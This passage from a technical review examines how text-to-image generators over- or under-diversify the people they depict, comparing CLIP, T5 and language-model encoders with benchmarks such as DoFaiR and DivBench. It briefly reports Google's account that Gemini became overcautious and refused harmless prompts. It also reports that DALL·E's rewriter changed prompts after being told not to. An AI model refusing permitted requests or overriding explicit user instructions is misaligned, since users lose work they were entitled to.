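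A linear probe would help with the two less favourable outcomes. It would be trained on the same frozen vectors to predict "vary" or "hold back", and could show whether the distinction carries over to unseen cues before anyone trains a generator. If the probe succeeds and the U-Net fails, the encoder isn't the cause. Repeating the training with a stronger encoder would be a further check. For testing, DivBench, from Friedrich and colleagues, measures both too little and too much diversity, and *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides 756 fact-checked test cases.

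No one seems to have published the full experiment. The nearest substitute is a test by Gandikota and colleagues on artists' names. They kept the encoder frozen, removed the styles of 10 artists from the model, and put varying numbers of other artists on a preserve list, which served as the contrast examples. They then checked the images for 100 artists who were on neither list. With at least 500 artists preserved, those images hardly changed, so the protection extended to names the edit had never used.

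Simple arithmetic may explain much of this success. If the edited matrix leaves every preserved vector's output unchanged, it also leaves unchanged the output for any weighted sum of those vectors:

$$c' = \sum_j \beta_j c_j \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; Wc' = \sum_j \beta_j W_{\text{old}}\,c_j = W_{\text{old}}\,c'.$$

Each token vector has 768 numbers, so preserving 500 names can constrain a large part of the space. A new artist's vector may lie mostly within that part, in which case the artist could be preserved even if the model has learned nothing general about artists. The same effect could hinder diversity, because "a soldier today" and "a soldier in 1943" have so much in common. Preserving enough historical soldiers could constrain the directions that the modern ones need in order to vary.

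## Diversity added through the prompt, with CLIP and with stronger encoders

Fine-tuning for fairness changes a generator's weights, but developers can also add diversity without changing them, by rewriting the prompt or steering the image during generation. These methods also provide a test of the claim about CLIP. If generators over-diversify because CLIP drops the context, the same intervention should do less harm in a generator with a stronger text encoder.

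### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to show white people. Friedrich and colleagues also mention female popes. Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

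In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

This sounds much like training without contrast examples, but it is a company's brief account of its own mistake, and "tuned" is ambiguous. Google may have trained the image model differently or instructed Gemini's language model to rewrite prompts. The trouble generating images of white people is also hard to blame on a text encoder, since "white" is a common word that states the attribute directly.

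Raghavan names Imagen 2 as the image model involved, while Friedrich and colleagues name Imagen 3. Raghavan's post is the better evidence because it is Google's own statement, and Google released Imagen 3 only later that year. The post doesn't name Imagen 2's text encoder, but the original Imagen, from 2022, used T5 rather than CLIP. If Imagen 2 kept that design, the best-known case of over-diversification happened in a generator that didn't encode its prompts with CLIP.

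### What rewriting puts into the prompt

OpenAI had faced the same problem earlier. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, like "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The rule depends only on whether the prompt specifies race or gender. "A Viking" specifies neither, so a system that followed the rule literally would diversify Vikings no matter how good its text encoder was.

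In ChatGPT, GPT-4 writes the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to look White, female and young by default, so the company tuned ChatGPT to specify more varied people when the user hadn't said what they should look like. Early versions of this tuning sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for them or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

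In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one user quotes what they say is part of the rewriting instructions: "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people". The quoted line also includes an instruction to give each person's descent and gender. Another contributor says the rewriting doesn't change characteristics the user has defined. If the quotation is accurate, the rewriting step applied diversity almost unconditionally, before the prompt reached the text encoder.

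The effect on the pictures was large. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) compared DALL·E 3 with SDXL, Stable Cascade and Meta's Emu on 30 prompts, nearly all of them professions. For "a surgeon", between 82% and 100% of the pictures from each of the other three models showed men, while 82% of DALL·E 3's showed women. Women outnumbered men in DALL·E 3's pictures for 28 of the 30 prompts, including those for pilots and chief executives.

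OpenAI's API returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, so Hammad and Sowah could see how the system had changed their prompts. It had expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they asked it not to modify the prompt, it rewrote the prompt anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. If the encoder receives "a South Asian woman", a picture of a South Asian woman is correct, so any mistake about who should appear is already in the rewritten prompt.

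Even when a prompt is rewritten to add diversity, an attribute meant for one person can still appear on another. OpenAI shows DALL·E 3 images of a woman playing the violin beside a man strumming a guitar. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too. When it called him African, the violinist didn't change in the same way. DALL·E 3 uses a T5 encoder, so leakage also occurs without CLIP, though a few example images can't show how often.

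### Historical events, with and without a request for diversity

Wan and colleagues' benchmark, DoFaiR, is the most direct measure of over-diversification. It has 756 items, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each item names a historical event and a group of participants, such as the delegates at a particular congress, and lists which demographic groups were among them.

To build the items, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o propose events for different periods, cultures and majority groups. They then searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part, and had GPT-4o label the groups from those passages. Two annotators checked 130 items and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

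Each generator had to draw the faces of representative participants. FairFace then assigned every face to one of seven racial groups. The main score compares the groups in the picture with those in the historical record:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly left out}}{7}.$$

If everyone at an event was White, a picture with White, Black and East Asian faces is right about five of the seven groups, because it shows White people and leaves out four groups that weren't there. It scores 5/7, or 71%. A related score depends only on which group is the largest in the picture.

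Wan and colleagues tested plain prompts and two kinds of request for diversity. One request asks for people from diverse racial groups. The other adds a condition to the prompt, "if all individuals can be" a participant irrespective of skin colour or race. For DALL·E 3, they also tried a remedy in which a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the event and adds the facts to the prompt. These are the results for race:

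| Prompt (accuracy, %) | Stable Diffusion 2.0: groups present | Stable Diffusion 2.0: largest group | DALL·E 3: groups present | DALL·E 3: largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.70 | 78.23 | 64.90 | 77.38 |
| "Diverse groups" request | 58.56 | 76.06 | 56.63 | 72.29 |
| "If all individuals" request | 60.79 | 77.41 | 56.39 | 72.15 |
| "Diverse groups" request plus facts | not tested | not tested | 68.55 | 78.18 |
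| "If all individuals" request plus facts | not tested | not tested | 69.46 | 81.06 |

When prompts asked for diversity, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which gets all its text input from an OpenCLIP encoder, lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy on the groups present. DALL·E 3, which uses T5, lost more than 8 points. The claim about CLIP predicts a larger loss for Stable Diffusion 2.0 than for DALL·E 3.

This is not good evidence in favor of CLIP, because Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's interface, which has GPT-4 rewrite prompts. DALL·E 3's encoder therefore probably never received their request for diversity as they wrote it. It may have received a list of specific people of different descents, in which case the extra loss measures how readily GPT-4 follows a request for diversity.

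Stable Diffusion may also have lost less because the request only partly affected its images. If a generator can't interpret "irrespective of their skin color", the phrase can't make it overcorrect. The two generators also differ in size, training data and image network, and FairFace may classify faces from one more accurately than faces from the other.

Much of the error was present without a request for diversity. With the plain prompt, DALL·E 3's accuracy was 64.9%, which means that a typical picture had errors in about two and a half of the seven groups. The diversity requests raised this to about three. Pictures included 1.3 groups too many on average with the plain prompt, possibly because of OpenAI's own prompt rewriting, and about two too many with the requests.

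The requests didn't always reduce accuracy. With DALL·E 3, they raised the number of groups shown in 54.7% of the race items, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the other 36.2%, the added groups didn't make the picture less accurate overall, presumably because some of them belonged there.

DALL·E 3 did better with the facts added than with the plain prompt. As with the rewritten prompts in WISE, much of the original failure was therefore in inferring who had taken part. The size of the gain is less certain, because the method for adding facts searched Wikipedia with the same procedure that Wan and colleagues used to write the answer key.

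They also asked a language model to reason step by step before writing the prompt. In one of their examples, the model correctly concluded that only men had taken part in the event, but it still followed the request for diversity and planned how to include women. For race, step-by-step reasoning did help, bringing accuracy back to between 63% and 65%.

Stable Diffusion could not use the added facts. In early trials it failed to produce meaningful pictures from such long prompts, which Wan and colleagues attributed to weak comprehension of long text. CLIP's limit of 77 tokens probably contributed. This limits CLIP's usefulness for supplying context in the prompt, but the problem comes from the length of the text and has little to do with binding.

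### Steering with and without regard to the prompt

DivBench, the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, also covers the opposite fault. It has only 60 prompts, all of them short: 20 leave gender and race open, 20 determine gender and 20 determine race. Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine models and had the vision-language model Llava classify the people. They then computed

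$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{all groups shown}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{all correct groups}}.$$

Low precision indicates too much diversity, and low recall indicates too little. For example, a generator that draws both men and women for "pope" has a precision of one half for gender, while one that draws only men for "farmer" has perfect precision but a recall of one half.

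Nearly all the unmodified models had high precision, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, whose only text encoders are CLIP-style. A generator that always drew white men would score well on popes and American presidents but badly on the empresses, nuns, samurai and Maasai people also on the list. To score well overall, a generator has to change whom it draws when the prompt changes, and CLIP's vectors evidently contain enough information for that.

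Most of the models had low recall, meaning they usually showed too little diversity. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the highest recall but also showed the most groups that didn't belong. Firefly is a closed commercial system, so it's hard to tell whether its encoder or its way of adding diversity is responsible.

With so few prompts, a handful of doubtful labels could shift the scores. The list of prompts with a determined race includes "Olympic medal winner", which is surely a mistake. The classifier's only options were African, East Asian, Indian and Western, and a sheikha fits none of these well.

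The more informative experiment used one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with three ways of adding diversity:

- Random steering pushes each picture towards "male" or "female" with equal probability, whatever the prompt, and does the same for race.
- Context-aware steering first has the language model Llama 3 fill in which genders and descents the subject of the prompt could have. It does this several times and takes a majority vote. The method then steers only the attributes that Llama 3 left open.
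- Prompt rewriting uses the same answers from Llama 3 but writes the chosen attributes into the prompt.

Random steering lowered precision, while the two methods that consulted Llama 3 kept it high. Prompt rewriting did best on both precision and recall.

Friedrich and colleagues say that Llama 3 makes up for the limited contextual awareness of encoders like CLIP, but their experiment gives this claim little support. Random steering over-diversified in Stable Diffusion 3.5 even though that model, like SD3, has a T5 encoder as well as two CLIP-style ones. Random steering also ignores the prompt by design, so it would still push half the pictures towards "female" if an encoder conveyed "pope" perfectly.

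The best evidence against their reading is the unsteered model, which used the same encoders and prompts and rarely drew groups that didn't belong. The encoders had therefore passed on whatever information the model needed to draw a pope as a man. The steering method lacked this information until Llama 3 supplied it.

Their reading could still be partly right, because steering should override a faint cue more easily than a strong one. Friedrich and colleagues observed that models do better when a word states an attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when it only implies one, as "pope" does. One could test the claim about steering by applying equally strong random steering to generators with different encoders. Another test would run a "vary or hold back" probe on CLIP's vectors instead of Llama 3's. If it did about as well, nothing would need to compensate for CLIP.

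*FairImagen* similarly holds the generator fixed, comparing methods in SD3 on three prompts that imply men: "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairPrompt, which adds demographic words to the prompts and spreads them evenly across the images, added women. *FairImagen*'s own method, which edits the prompt's vectors, left the people mostly male. Both methods used the same encoders, so the difference must come from the intervention.

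It may also come from how strongly each method alters the images. On ordinary occupations, where a score of 1 means equal numbers of men and women, SD3 scored 0.17 unmodified, 0.56 with edited vectors and 0.73 with FairPrompt. FairPrompt improved the results for open prompts most and also did the most damage to the others, as one would expect if neither method checks what the prompt determines.

*FairImagen* includes a rare comparison of one diversity method across encoders. With CLIP, T5 and OpenCLIP, the method's balance scores were 0.560, 0.572 and 0.573 for gender and 0.389, 0.386 and 0.387 for race. When the method adjusted for gender and race together, CLIP did slightly better than the others on gender, at 0.54 against 0.48. The scores cover only occupations, so they don't show how the encoders compare on popes and kings. The generator, SD3, was trained with all three encoders, so switching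 between them here probably affects which vectors the method edits more than what information the generator can use.

### Generators that use a language model as their encoder

If encoding the prompt more accurately were enough to produce appropriate diversity, generators that use a language model as their encoder should freely vary the people they depict when the prompt allows it.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image generators that use language models as text encoders (Qwen-Image, FLUX.2, SANA 1.5 and OmniGen2) with four that use CLIP and T5 (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1). It used 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations, from a bare "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures for each prompt. The systems with language models followed the prompts more closely, but the people they generated were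 more alike at every level of prompt detail. The two groups also differ in training, so the encoder may not be the whole cause.

Park and colleagues traced part of the skew to the text side. These systems give the language model a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, along with the user's words. Removing the system prompt weakened the association between neutral occupations and gender in the text vectors. When the researchers decoded the vectors into text, they often found gendered words that the user hadn't written. The demographic attributes in this text matched those in the image 64% of the time. So a strong encoder can also reduce diversity by adding details that the prompt left unspecified.

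They then changed the instructions and measured the skew on the bare occupation prompts, where 0 is an even mix of groups and 1 is the most uneven:

| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| A fixed request for fairness | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Written for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FairPro has the language model look for stereotyped assumptions a prompt might trigger, then write instructions to vary only what the user left unspecified. For "a female data engineer", it keeps the gender and varies age, ethnicity and appearance. The fixed request made results slightly worse in both systems.

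This affects how to interpret DivBench. Deciding separately what to vary also helps in Qwen-Image, whose encoder is already a large vision-language model, so the benefit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 is weak evidence of a defect in CLIP. However, the skew is still high with FairPro, and Park and colleagues do not score attributes that the prompt specifies. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would avoid adding diversity to an image of a medieval king.

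An image generator may not depict an attribute even when the prompt states it. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same scene, but one is neutral, one adds a stereotyped attribute and one adds its opposite. They selected scenes for which Qwen-Image's pictures from the neutral prompt leaned towards the stereotype, so the benchmark concentrates on difficult cases.

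When all three pictures from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype anyway for 31% of the requests for the opposite. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. A language model's vectors very likely encode "woman", so the image network, or its training, must be overriding the word.

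Stable Diffusion 3 had the same weakness. Dai and colleagues grouped the scenes by how strong the model's own default was, and the gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero in the weakest group to 59 points in the strongest. In Qwen-Image's strongest group, the gap was 43 points. Qwen-Image's better encoder may have helped a little, but the models differ in many other ways, and the scenes were chosen from Qwen-Image's failures.

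These failures produce too little diversity, but a similar failure could produce too much. If a default learned in training can outweigh the explicit word "woman", a strong push for diversity can presumably outweigh the gender implied by "pope", whichever encoder is used.

Recent audits of commercial systems also find too little variety more often than too much. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly generated white, light-skinned people when the prompt didn't specify race or skin tone. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several generations of models with American workforce data. Women make up 48% of scientists in that data, but they appeared in only 1% to 18% of the models' pictures of scientists.

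In November 2026, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* reported that Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% relative to the US census when prompted with occupations. The error of the Google models in these audits is the opposite of Gemini's in 2024, when it showed too few white people.

The same study tested surnames, a kind of cue that CLIP supposedly loses. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the racial mix came close to the census figures in every model, including a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The models did much worse on surnames and places with a large Black population. Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. A model that matches the census figures for "Kim" can evidently use a surname, so the poor results for other names may have more to do with what the models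 associate with those names than with losing the cue.

These audits didn't use prompts in which history determines who should appear. Over-diversification therefore seems to be unmeasured in generators with language-model encoders, and these generators might handle a request for diversity better than DALL·E 3 did in DoFaiR. Running DoFaiR on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with identical requests and no automatic rewriting, would test this.

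### Leaving the decision to a rule or a user

Methods from 2026 mostly leave the generator unchanged and decide what should vary before it receives the prompt. They differ in who makes that decision.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses a fixed rule to decide which attributes to vary. It keeps any attribute that the user states, as in "a female nurse", and aims for an even mix when the prompt is neutral. It looks up the prompt in a collection of about 1,200 statements about stereotypes and cultures, then has GPT-4o rewrite the prompt. It accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite stays close to the original and GPT-4o rates it as fair enough.

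This rule is much the same as the one OpenAI announced for DALL·E 2, and it has the same gap. The prompt "a Founding Father" states no race, so the rule treats race as open unless GPT-4o overrides this. The evaluation covers 100 prompts about occupations in eight generators and includes no historical subjects. Some results got worse in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which uses CLIP, and Gemini 3 Pro, so the declines aren't evidence against CLIP in particular.

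*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota et al., 2026) lets the user say what should vary. For a prompt about people at a table with laptops, the user might request variety in the camera angle or in "people's ethnicity". A language model then writes a set of prompts. The researchers trained it with a reward for the requested kind of variety and a penalty for straying from the original prompt. On average across four open models, the requested variety rose 2.3-fold, while agreement with the original prompt fell by less than 2%.

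The user now decides what diversity suits the context, so the method doesn't need to infer that a pope should be a man. It also hasn't had to avoid adding diversity where the context rules it out, since Khanuja and colleagues removed prompts about named real people from the training data.

One of their comparisons does test an intervention that ignores the prompt. The method, CADS, makes the pictures more varied by adding noise to the text vectors, which blurs what the prompt conveys. It lowered agreement with the prompt by 5.2% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 7.5% in the Large version and 9.1% in Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image's language-model encoder thus did not reduce the loss, although CADS also added more variety there, so agreement fell no more per unit of added variety than in the other two. The measure covers everything in the picture, not only the people.

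*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system in which the user chooses a target distribution or has a language model look one up. In their example for "doctor", the language model returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with sources and a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" in those proportions. They tested it with 36 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its variant Realistic Vision, SDXL Turbo and DALL·E 2, and skin tones shifted in the intended direction.

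All four generators depend on CLIP, so a CLIP-based generator can produce a chosen mix of people across single-person portraits when each prompt states who should appear. In principle, a target of 100% men for "pope" would keep the same system from adding women, although Nizam and Davis tested only occupations and everyday descriptions.

The difficulty then lies in choosing the target. If the language model finds no reliable statistics, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets something else. This suits "a smiling person". But "a soldier in 1943" could easily trigger the same default, because good figures on the skin tones of the world's armies that year probably don't exist. For "a German soldier in 1943", equal shares would be badly wrong, and a better text encoder would only make the generator follow those shares more reliably.
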